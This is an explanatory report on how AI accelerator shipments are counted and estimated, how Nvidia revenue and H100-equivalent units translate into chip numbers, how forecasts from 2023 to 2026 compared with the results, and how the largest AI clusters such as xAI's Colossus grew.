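# AI chip shipments and cluster growth from 2023 to 2026, and how the forecasts were revised

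## How AI chips and clusters are counted

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are data-centre processors built for the parallel arithmetic behind AI models, mainly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia sells more of them than any other company, and its revenue shows how fast the market has grown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in its fiscal year 2023, which ended in January 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on AI chips. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, about seven times as much as in all of fiscal 2023.

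Nvidia has to publish its revenue, but chip companies do not regularly publish how many chips they sell. Most volume figures are therefore either outsiders' estimates or numbers that an executive gave once, on stage or on an earnings call. These figures are also in different units, so two that differ by a factor of two can describe the same chips.

### From wafer to cluster

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but do not make them. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Three other firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the stacked memory that feeds data to the compute dies. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS to join the dies and memory into a package, which is the finished chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts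 TSMC's share of this kind of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. TSMC's CoWoS lines therefore limit how many accelerators can be made each year.

Assemblers mount the packages in servers, typically eight per server in the H100 generation, or in racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia sells some complete systems, while Dell, Supermicro and others build many of the rest. This stage is the hardest for outsiders to follow because it is spread across several regions. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places it in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Finally, an operator installs the racks and connects them into a cluster, a group of accelerators that can work on one job, usually at one site.

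Each step takes time. TSMC allocates CoWoS wafers before any chips ship, and packages leave its lines some time before customers receive the servers that contain them. The servers must then be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, inferred a longer delay of about a year before new GPUs earn money. He based this on Microsoft having its first rack of GB200s, a Blackwell system, running in October 2024 and OpenAI releasing its first model trained partly on such racks in December 2025. A year is probably too long an estimate for installation alone, because the interval starts with a single rack rather than a cluster and includes the time spent training the model.

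A shipment is a chip that its designer has sold or delivered, whether or not it is running. The installed base is all the chips delivered so far, minus those that owners have retired. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up most of the total.

### The units

Seven units turn up regularly in counts and forecasts. The prices and conversions in this table are Epoch AI's.

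| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Die | One piece of silicon | Two compute dies in a Blackwell package |
| Package | One finished chip, by the usual convention one GPU | 72 in an NVL72 rack |
| Server | One box of accelerators | Eight GPUs in a standard H100 server |
| Rack | One cabinet working as a single system | NVL72: 72 packages, 144 dies |
| H100e | Computing power, in Nvidia H100s | One Google TPU v7 is about 2.3 H100e |
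| Dollar | The price the buyer pays | About $12,000 for a TPU v7, $25,000 or so for an H100 |
| Watt | Electric power, of the chip or of the whole site | 700 watts for an H100 chip, roughly double with overheads |

The size of an order for a million TPU v7 chips, Google's accelerator of late 2025, depends heavily on the unit used. Such an order is realistic, since SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. The order would contain one million packages and provide about 2.3 million H100e of computing power. It would cost about $12 billion, which would buy only 480,000 H100s at $25,000 each. That number is lower partly because Google pays Broadcom, the partner that has its chips made, while H100 buyers pay Nvidia, which takes a much larger margin.

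Growth rates also depend on the unit. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips in the mix were more powerful.

Large contracts are now usually measured in watts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported a plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, with a first tranche of $35 billion for a one-gigawatt deployment. A power figure can cover the chips alone or the whole data centre. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously, and notes that a data centre as a whole draws about twice that. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*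 put the chips sold to date at more than 15 million H100e and over 10 gigawatts, excluding those overheads. The difference matters most when estimating chip numbers from power. A supply of 100 megawatts would run about 143,000 H100s at 700 watts each, but only about 67,000 at 1,500 watts, a more realistic allowance that includes each chip's share of the server and network.

### Dies and packages

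Until 2025, the meaning of "GPU" was rarely ambiguous. Each GPU in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, is one package with one compute die. Blackwell, the next generation, has two dies per package. Nvidia at first still called each package a GPU, so the rack with 72 packages is named NVL72.

In a March 2025 speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would count each die as a GPU, instead of each package. "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," he said (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). He presented the rack for the following generation, Vera Rubin, as NVL144, though SemiAnalysis pointed out that it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack. Nvidia later went back to counting packages in the rack's name (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*), and Nvidia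 (2026) used "Vera Rubin NVL72" when it launched the platform in January.

Counting dies instead of packages can make reported growth look much larger. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) gave the March speech's figures for the four top cloud providers, which bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, in 2025. That is an increase of 38 percent in packages or 177 percent in dies. Both figures are correct, and a Blackwell package does contain more silicon than a Hopper one, but comparing the 3.6 million with an analyst's estimate in packages makes Nvidia's sales look twice as large as they are.

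The rack count returned to the older convention of one GPU per package, but not all sales figures did. In October 2025 Huang showed a slide with 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped and a note in small print that each chip counted as two. Epoch AI therefore reads the figure as 3 million packages, and the 20 million GPUs that Nvidia projected on the same occasion likewise amount to 10 million packages. The factor may not stay at two, because the Rubin Ultra design that Huang described in March 2025 had four dies in one package.

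### H100-equivalents and their limits

A count of packages gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. The H100-equivalent corrects for this by using the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as a yardstick. Epoch AI's formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI chose this length because AI developers now use it widely for inference (running a finished model) and the major laboratories also use it in training. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100 on this measure, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, counts as about a quarter.

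Some sources define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines it by 16-bit performance, 989 trillion operations per second. The difference is usually small, since a chip's peak rate tends to double when the length of the numbers halves, but it can be larger for some chips. One published specification for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 lists 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e, while another lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.35 H100e under the treaty's definition. Cambricon's public specifications are patchy, so bad data may explain part of the gap.

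A more serious limit is that the unit is based on peak specifications, meaning the arithmetic a chip could do if it never had to wait. The formula leaves out memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and software quality, all of which affect the performance a user gets. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet Epoch AI counts each chip as exactly one H100e. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training, because arithmetic is typically the bottleneck there. During inference, a chip may spend much of its time waiting for data.

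For that reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. The two measures have already grown at different rates. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that world capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A total in H100e is still the best single figure for comparing different chips, but it is a poor guide to how many AI agents the world's hardware can run.

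### Fiscal years

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 roughly matches calendar 2026.

| Nvidia fiscal period | Months covered | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion |
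| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion |
| 2027, third quarter only | August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion |

Readers who mistake Nvidia's fiscal 2027 for calendar 2027 will date every stage of the boom a year late and judge forecasts for calendar 2026 against the wrong results. Broadcom's fiscal quarters run about two months ahead of calendar quarters, which creates a smaller discrepancy. Epoch AI converts both companies' figures to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were even within each fiscal period. Sales were usually rising, so the conversion dates some chips slightly too early.

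### How people estimate and forecast volumes

The most common way to estimate shipments is to divide revenue by price. The analyst splits a company's AI chip revenue among the products on sale and divides each part by that product's average selling price. The typical error is using the wrong price. Revenue of $10 billion implies 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, but about 333,000 at $30,000. Reported prices often cover a whole server, and by one estimate an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38 percent more than the GPUs inside it. Getting the product mix wrong also distorts the count, because the H20, a cut-down chip for China, sold for around half the price of an H100. Epoch AI once found a bug in its Nvidia model that had set prices for 2024 and 2025 too high and so made the chip counts too low. Even careful estimates can differ from a company's own count. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate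 of Blackwell shipments to October 2025 was about 15 percent below Nvidia's figure.

All such estimates also depend on the reported revenue being accurate. In November 2026 American media reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* said the inquiry was at an early stage and might end without charges, so there is no reason yet to adjust any count.

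Supply-chain estimates are based on how many CoWoS wafers TSMC can process, how many packages each wafer yields and which customers have reserved them. Capacity is a sensible guide to sales while demand exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports it still does. Unlike revenue figures, capacity also gives an indication of sales in the coming year. The typical error is to count reserved capacity as delivered chips. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of Amazon's Trainium3 chips that year, but Trainium3 became generally available only in December.

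A company's own disclosure is more reliable than either method when its meaning is clear. In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which showed that Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million was about 1.8 times too high. The typical error with disclosures is misreading what the company counted. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Huang's totals for Hopper and Blackwell left out China. People also misuse guidance, a company's published forecast of its own revenue or spending, by quoting a target as though it were a result. Intel set a goal of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators for 2025, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of that year, and Epoch AI doubts that it came close to the goal.

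For dates several years away, forecasters mostly extend a trend, and they typically err by assuming that a boom's growth rate will last. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You described this as a slowdown from the surge of 2023. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies sales by about 16, compared with 27 for growth of 3 times a year.

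## Nvidia's shipments in 2023 and 2024

The forecasts published at the start of the boom, by contrast, were too low. On 24 May 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors to expect revenue of $11.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter from May to July. Analysts had expected $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom*, so the guidance was 53 percent above their forecast.

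Nvidia issued its revenue guidance for the second quarter of fiscal 2024 more than three weeks into the quarter, but the guidance was still too low. Data-centre revenue was $10.32 billion, up from $4.28 billion in the previous quarter. TrendForce's *Strong Cloud AI Server Demand Propels NVIDIA’s FY2Q24 Data Center Business* (2023) put this at about 76 percent of the company's total revenue, which implies a total of roughly $13.5 billion, 23 percent above the guidance.

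Longer forecasts missed by much more. Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance*, written just after the guidance, predicted data-centre revenue of $7.6 billion for the quarter and said Nvidia could hold that level for the rest of the year. Morningstar expected annual data-centre revenue to double from $15 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $30 billion in fiscal 2025. That is roughly four quarters at $7.6 billion, so the forecast implied a plateau after the initial jump. Nvidia passed $30 billion a year early, in fiscal 2024, and Data Center Dynamics reported $115.2 billion for fiscal 2025, nearly four times the forecast.

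The main forecast of chip numbers, rather than revenue, came from the Financial Times in August 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* (2023), the newspaper cited three people familiar with Nvidia's plans and reported that the company would ship about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Will Nvidia Rise Further Next Year... Quadrupling Shipments of $40,000 AI Chips* gave the 2023 figure as 550,000. H100s were sold out well into 2024, so the forecast depended almost entirely on how many chips Nvidia could get made.

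Tom's Hardware checked whether the plan was feasible. At most about 65 H100 dies fit on a wafer, so 2 million chips would need nearly 31,000 wafers. TSMC produced around 150,000 comparable wafers a month, so Nvidia would need about a fifth of one month's output, or less than 2 percent of a year's. Wafer supply was therefore unlikely to hold Nvidia back, although the article called the number a sizeable fraction of monthly output. CoWoS packaging was a tighter limit because TSMC was already struggling to meet demand for it, and Nvidia also needed much more high-bandwidth memory.

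### The TechInsights count

In 2024 the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia had shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, out of 3.85 million from all vendors (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). Its estimate for Nvidia was about seven times the Financial Times figure for the same year.

The revenue figure from the same study explains most of the difference. eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* gave it as $36.2 billion:

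$36.2 billion ÷ 3.76 million = about $9,600 per GPU

No credible report puts the price of an H100 near $9,600. Even the A100, the H100's predecessor, cost about $10,000 in 2023. The count must therefore include many much cheaper cards. Nvidia sells several to data centres, such as the L4 and the L40, for running smaller models and for graphics work. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024) reported that TechInsights defines its market as all processors designed for data centres, which is consistent with this.

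Smaller, cheaper cards could have made up most of the units. If Nvidia's flagship chips averaged $25,000 and everything else averaged $2,000, round numbers chosen for illustration, about 1.25 million flagship chips and 2.5 million smaller cards would match TechInsights' totals for units and revenue. The smaller cards would then account for two thirds of the units but only about a seventh of the revenue.

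In 2022, Nvidia's average price was also well below the $10,000 or more that its flagship A100 sold for. TechInsights' total for all vendors that year was 2.67 million GPUs, nearly all of them Nvidia's, and Nvidia's revenue from them was $10.9 billion, or around $4,100 each. The average price more than doubled in 2023 because H100s made up more of the mix. The 42 percent rise in units is therefore a poor measure of how fast the supply of chips for large AI models was growing.

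TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) uses a narrower definition. It puts the entire 2023 market at $17.7 billion and Nvidia's share at 65 percent, or about $11.5 billion. That is less than a third of the GPU study's $36.2 billion for Nvidia in the same year.

The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in a single quarter of 2023, which is probably too high unless the figure included other chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* found the estimate plausible, since 500,000 chips at $20,000 to $40,000 each would bring in $10 to $20 billion and Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $14.5 billion. But about 18 percent of data-centre revenue that year came from networking equipment, which leaves roughly $11.9 billion for computing products. If H100s made up 80 percent of that, a high share for 2023, Nvidia would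 have earned about $19,000 per chip, which is below that price range even though there was a shortage.

### Epoch AI's revenue model

*Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates shipments of Nvidia's flagship chips from the company's reported revenue. It leaves out the cheap cards, which makes it the most useful count for AI purposes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation.

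Epoch AI's estimate starts with what Nvidia calls compute revenue, which is data-centre revenue without networking. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A small part of it comes from software and cloud services, about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI subtracts between 1 and 4 percent.

The model next divides the remaining revenue among the chips on sale. Nvidia does not publish a regular breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal on earnings calls. By January 2023, for example, H100 revenue was already much higher than A100 revenue, and by that September Nvidia described the A100 generation as being at its tail end. For chips made for China, the model uses China's share of Nvidia's sales. That share was 19 percent while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800, the Chinese versions of the A100 and H100, and about 13 percent in 2024, when the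 weaker H20 had replaced them.

The last step is to divide by price. Epoch AI gives every price a range instead of a single value and runs the calculation many times with different draws from those ranges. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent interval of 676,000 to 930,000. (The model treats the two as one product.)

These are the totals for each calendar year, added up from the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026:

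| Chip | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 890,000 | 2.67 million |
| A100 and A800 | 290,000 | none |
| H800 (China) | 120,000 | none |
| H20 (China) | none | 960,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | none | 200,000 |
| All flagship chips | 1.29 million | 3.84 million |

The 2023 total of 1.29 million is close to the 1.25 million flagship chips in the rough calculation from TechInsights' figures, so the two counts are compatible. But combining them into one series would be misleading. Nvidia's shipments would appear to have barely grown, from TechInsights' 3.76 million in 2023 to 3.84 million in 2024, when shipments of flagship chips had tripled.

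The chips in the 2024 total also differ widely in computing power. H20s made up a quarter of the units, but each has only about 15 percent of an H100's peak 8-bit computing power, so they supplied about 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia shipped that year. The 200,000 Blackwell packages supplied more than three times as much as the H20s.

Epoch AI's flagship counts are probably slightly too high because it assumes no sales of the L40 and other lesser cards, and so attributes their revenue to the H100. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion for 2023, which would be 5 to 8 percent of that fiscal year's compute revenue. If the small cards in TechInsights' count brought in about $5 billion, the share would be 13 percent.

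### What an H100 cost

The last step depends on the price, and public quotes for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Part of the spread comes from quotes for whole servers. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis put the price per GPU at about $24,000 for the chips alone and $34,000 for the complete server. Prices also changed over time. Asia Business Daily reported prices of up to $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. By September 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had cut its price to between $20,000 and $23,000.

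The price a buyer paid can also differ from what Nvidia earned, because other firms assembled most H100 servers and Nvidia received nothing for the parts they supplied. The model needs Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which should be somewhat above the price of a bare chip and well below the per-GPU price of a server.

Epoch AI estimated that a Hopper chip sold for $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025, with central values of about $30,700, $28,200 and $25,600. The 2024 range is higher than price reports from late that year would support for the H100 alone, partly because it also reflects the H200. The H200's 61 gigabytes of extra memory cost Nvidia roughly $1,000. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 percent, a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, so the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price. At least one analyst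 expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024.

The H20's price is better established. Most reports put it at $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI used a central value of about $12,200.

### Fiscal 2025 step by step

The calculation below covers fiscal 2025, which nearly matches calendar 2024, because Nvidia disclosed its Blackwell revenue for that year. That revenue was $11 billion, all in the final quarter. The calculation uses single central values instead of the model's ranges.

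| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | As reported | $102.3 billion |
| Remove software and cloud | Less 3 percent | $99.2 billion |
| Remove Blackwell | Less $11.0 billion | $88.2 billion |
| Separate out the H20 | 13 percent of $99.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Left for H100 and H200 | $88.2 billion less $12.9 billion | $75.3 billion |
| H100 and H200 units | $75.3 billion ÷ $28,200 | 2.67 million |
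| H20 units | $12.9 billion ÷ $12,200 | 1.06 million |

At about $37,000 each, the Blackwell revenue adds another 300,000 packages, for a total of roughly 4 million chips.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed H100 price. At $25,000, the bottom of the 2024 range, the same $75.3 billion buys 3.0 million chips, and at $32,000, the top, it buys 2.35 million. Around the central price, each $1,000 increase lowers the estimate by about 95,000 chips. For the H20, a price of $10,000 gives 1.3 million units and $15,000 gives 860,000.

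The split between chips matters less, but it can change the total number of chips for the same revenue. If H20s made up 10 percent of hardware revenue instead of 13 percent, about $3 billion would move to the H100 and H200. There would be 244,000 fewer H20s but only 106,000 more H100s and H200s, because each of those costs more than twice as much as an H20.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion in revenue. This agrees well with the model, but it is only a weak check because Epoch AI used the same report as evidence for the H20's price.

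### Huang's 4 million Hoppers

On 28 October 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put the Hopper generation's lifetime total at 4 million GPUs, excluding China, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). (He first said that the total excluded "China and Asia", then said only China.) CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gave the revenue from those chips as $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 each.

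The model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s for the same period, also excluding the chips made for China. That is about 8 percent more than Huang's figure, and rounding could explain the difference. Epoch AI notes that the head of a listed company is more likely to round a sales figure down than up.

The revenue figures agree much less closely. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of compute revenue to Hopper chips outside China, 26 percent more than Huang's $100 billion. The unit counts are close because Epoch's model also uses a higher average price, about $29,000 per chip. At Huang's $25,000 per chip, $126 billion would mean 5 million chips rather than 4 million.

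The high price was partly a response to Huang's figures. When researchers fixed the bug that had inflated the model's prices, the number of H100s and H200s rose above Nvidia's total. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), they then raised their price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count almost unchanged. Calibrating a model to a company's disclosure is reasonable, but it means the 4.3 million is not independent confirmation of the model. Comparing revenue is a harder test, and there the gap is $26 billion.

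Several things could explain the gap. Servers that Nvidia packaged itself made up about 20 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to one 2023 article. On that estimate, parts other than GPUs made up less than 10 percent, or at most about $13 billion of the $126 billion. L40s might account for another $5 billion or so over two years, if the analyst's forecast for 2023 was right and sales in 2024 were similar. Together these would cover about two thirds of the gap, and rounding in Huang's $100 billion could cover the rest. However, Huang may have included servers in his $100 billion, in which case their non-GPU parts would not explain any of the gap.

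The model may also assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its Blackwell count fell short of Nvidia's own, so moving some revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would improve both comparisons. However, Nvidia's statements about the 2025 split were fairly specific, which limits how much revenue could be moved.

These doubts hardly change the estimate for 2024. It falls from 2.67 million H100s and H200s to about 2.5 million if scaled down so that the generation's total matches Huang's 4 million. If Huang rounded down, the true number is between 2.5 million and 2.67 million.

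### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts before 24 May 2023: company revenue of $7.17 billion, May to July 2023 | About $13.5 billion | 1.9 |
| Nvidia, May 2023: $11.0 billion for the same quarter | About $13.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Morningstar, May 2023: data-centre revenue of about $30 billion in fiscal 2025 | $115.2 billion | 3.8 |
| Financial Times, August 2023: 500,000 to 550,000 H100s in 2023 | About 890,000 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
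| Financial Times, August 2023: 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 | 2.5 to 2.7 million, including H200s | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The Financial Times figures were the most accurate of the longer forecasts, but too low for both years. The error for 2023 was already becoming visible when the article came out. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia had shipped about 467,000 H100s by the end of September, before its largest quarter of the year. Half a million H100s at $30,700 each would also have brought in only about $15 billion, so about $23 billion of the fiscal year's compute revenue would have had to come from A100s, Chinese versions and cheap cards.

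Nvidia's 2024 revenue was too high for even the top of the range, 2 million chips, unless H100s were far more expensive than most reports indicate. To earn $75.3 billion from 2 million chips, Nvidia would have needed an average of more than $37,000 per chip, in a year when the price was falling towards the low $20,000s. Huang's total also suggests that the range is too low, and it doesn't depend on price. If Nvidia shipped 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, adding the model's estimate of about 750,000 for late 2022 and the first ten months of 2025 gives about 3.25 million Hoppers, well short of Huang's 4 million.

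The newspaper's sources may have been describing every chip built on the Hopper design, including those for China. If so, the forecast would be less accurate, because the 2024 total would be about 3.6 million.

The sources predicted growth much more accurately than the number of chips shipped. They expected H100 output to triple or quadruple from 2023 to 2024, and shipments of H100s and H200s did triple. Including the Chinese versions in both years, shipments grew about 3.6-fold. Most of the error for 2024 therefore came from starting with too low a figure for 2023, 500,000 chips instead of 890,000. Tripling or quadrupling 890,000 gives 2.7 to 3.6 million.

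## The growth of the largest AI clusters

Nvidia shipped about 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024. That year, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, put 100,000 H100s into one cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. A few months earlier, in June, the largest publicly known cluster was Meta's GenAI 2024a, with 24,576 H100s, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). It was one of a pair, and Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on one or the other.

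### Colossus

On 22 July 2024 Musk posted that training had started that morning on Colossus, a cluster with "100k liquid-cooled H100s" (Converge Digest). Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power of large data centres, puts Colossus at only 25,000 H100 equivalents on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. Musk posted on the second date that the full cluster had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024). Training in July therefore probably ran on part of the cluster.

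Either way, xAI built the cluster very quickly. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company had heard estimates that it would take 24 months. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, reports that training began just 19 days after the first rack arrived. Since chips can be installed this quickly, much of the usual delay between sale and use must come from waiting for buildings, power and the rest of the order.

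xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Counted from 2 September, that would be early December 2024, but Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025. The company's page also gives the size as 180,000 GPUs in one place and 200,000 in another. Pilz and colleagues use 200,000, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

They put the cluster's power at about 300 megawatts, which their formula reproduces:

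200,000 chips × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts

The factor of 2.03 covers the other server components and the network, and the factor of 1.10 covers cooling and losses in power conversion. The result is the site's maximum power draw, about as much as 250,000 American households use.

Pilz and colleagues' estimate of the hardware cost, $7 billion or $35,000 per GPU, is much less certain. Removing their allowances for servers, networking and a bulk discount gives a bare chip price of about $20,400, at the low end of what SemiAnalysis reported for late 2024. Epoch AI's central price for that year, $28,200, would raise the total to $9.7 billion. Pilz and colleagues say only that their cost estimates, which exclude the building, should usually be within a factor of three of the truth.

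By September 2025, Colossus had added about 30,000 GB200s to its 200,000 Hopper chips, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Epoch AI estimated the cluster's capacity that summer at 280,000 H100e, so the 30,000 new chips had added 80,000 H100e, or about 2.7 each.

### The growth rates since 2019

To measure how fast such systems had grown over six years, Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract system names and chip counts from the results. They found about 2,500 possible systems across more than 20,000 websites and checked them by hand. They also added systems from the Top500 list of supercomputers and from Epoch AI's data on AI models.

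To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating.

| Growth per year, 2019 to March 2025 | All leading systems | Leading company systems |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
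| Performance per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Power | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |

A cluster's performance is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip. Both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so total performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In company systems, the number of chips contributed more to growth than performance per chip. Performance per chip rose faster in the leading systems than in AI chips generally, where it grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, because the owners of leading systems mostly buy the newest chips. Power use grew more slowly than performance because each generation of chips did more arithmetic per watt.

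These rates are for a group of leading systems. The performance of the single largest system grew more slowly. In January 2019 the largest was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and required 13 megawatts of power. In March 2025 it was Colossus, with about 57 times Summit's performance, which is growth of 1.9 times a year. The group's rate is higher, presumably because Summit was far ahead of most other systems at the start. Growth at the top was also uneven, with the largest system's performance rising from about 14,600 to 24,600 H100e between June 2022 and June 2024, and then eightfold in nine months.

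### What public reports leave out

The researchers estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Coverage varies widely by chip type and company. The dataset includes 830,000 H100s and H200s, about 23 percent of the 3.56 million that Epoch AI counts as shipped in 2023 and 2024, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. It covers 43 percent of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

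Some companies announce their biggest clusters and keep quiet about the rest, which limits the harm that low coverage does to a study of the largest systems. Google seems to be an exception. Epoch AI's later estimates use satellite images and permits as well as announcements, so they can include sites whose owners disclose little. They put Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e in August 2024, more than three times the size of the Meta cluster at the top of the study's list for June. A site may hold several clusters, so Google did not necessarily have the largest one, but Meta may rank first partly because it published its numbers.

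Missing systems distort the growth rates if the share that is missing changes over time, and here it probably did. Governments are more open about their supercomputers than companies are, and government machines led the field in 2019, while company clusters led it in 2025. The searches therefore probably found a larger share of the largest systems at the start of the period than at the end, which would make the measured growth too slow. Publicity could have the opposite effect, since a company that wants attention may announce a cluster before all of it works, as Musk apparently did in July 2024. I trust the finding that performance grew between two and three times a year, but not the regression's narrower range of 2.4 to 2.7, which doesn't account for missing systems.

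### Chips owned, rented and clustered

The number of chips a company owns can be many times the number in its largest cluster. To check their coverage, Pilz and colleagues collected public figures for chip holdings at the end of 2024. They warn that nobody can verify the figures and that some contradict each other.

| Company | Public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 H100s | Inferred from a 19 percent share of Nvidia's revenue |
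| Meta | 350,000 H100s | Total holding |
| ByteDance | 310,000 Hopper chips | 2023 and 2024 |
| Tencent | 230,000 Hopper chips | 2024 only |
| Amazon | 200,000 H100s | 2024 only |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | 22,500 servers with eight GPUs each |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 GPUs | Estimated from a fleet of 250,000 |
| Google | 170,000 H100s | 2024 only, without TPUs |

Microsoft's range is wide because the researchers applied the 19 percent to figures from 2.5 million to 4.5 million H100s. Applying it to Epoch AI's figure of 3.56 million gives about 680,000.

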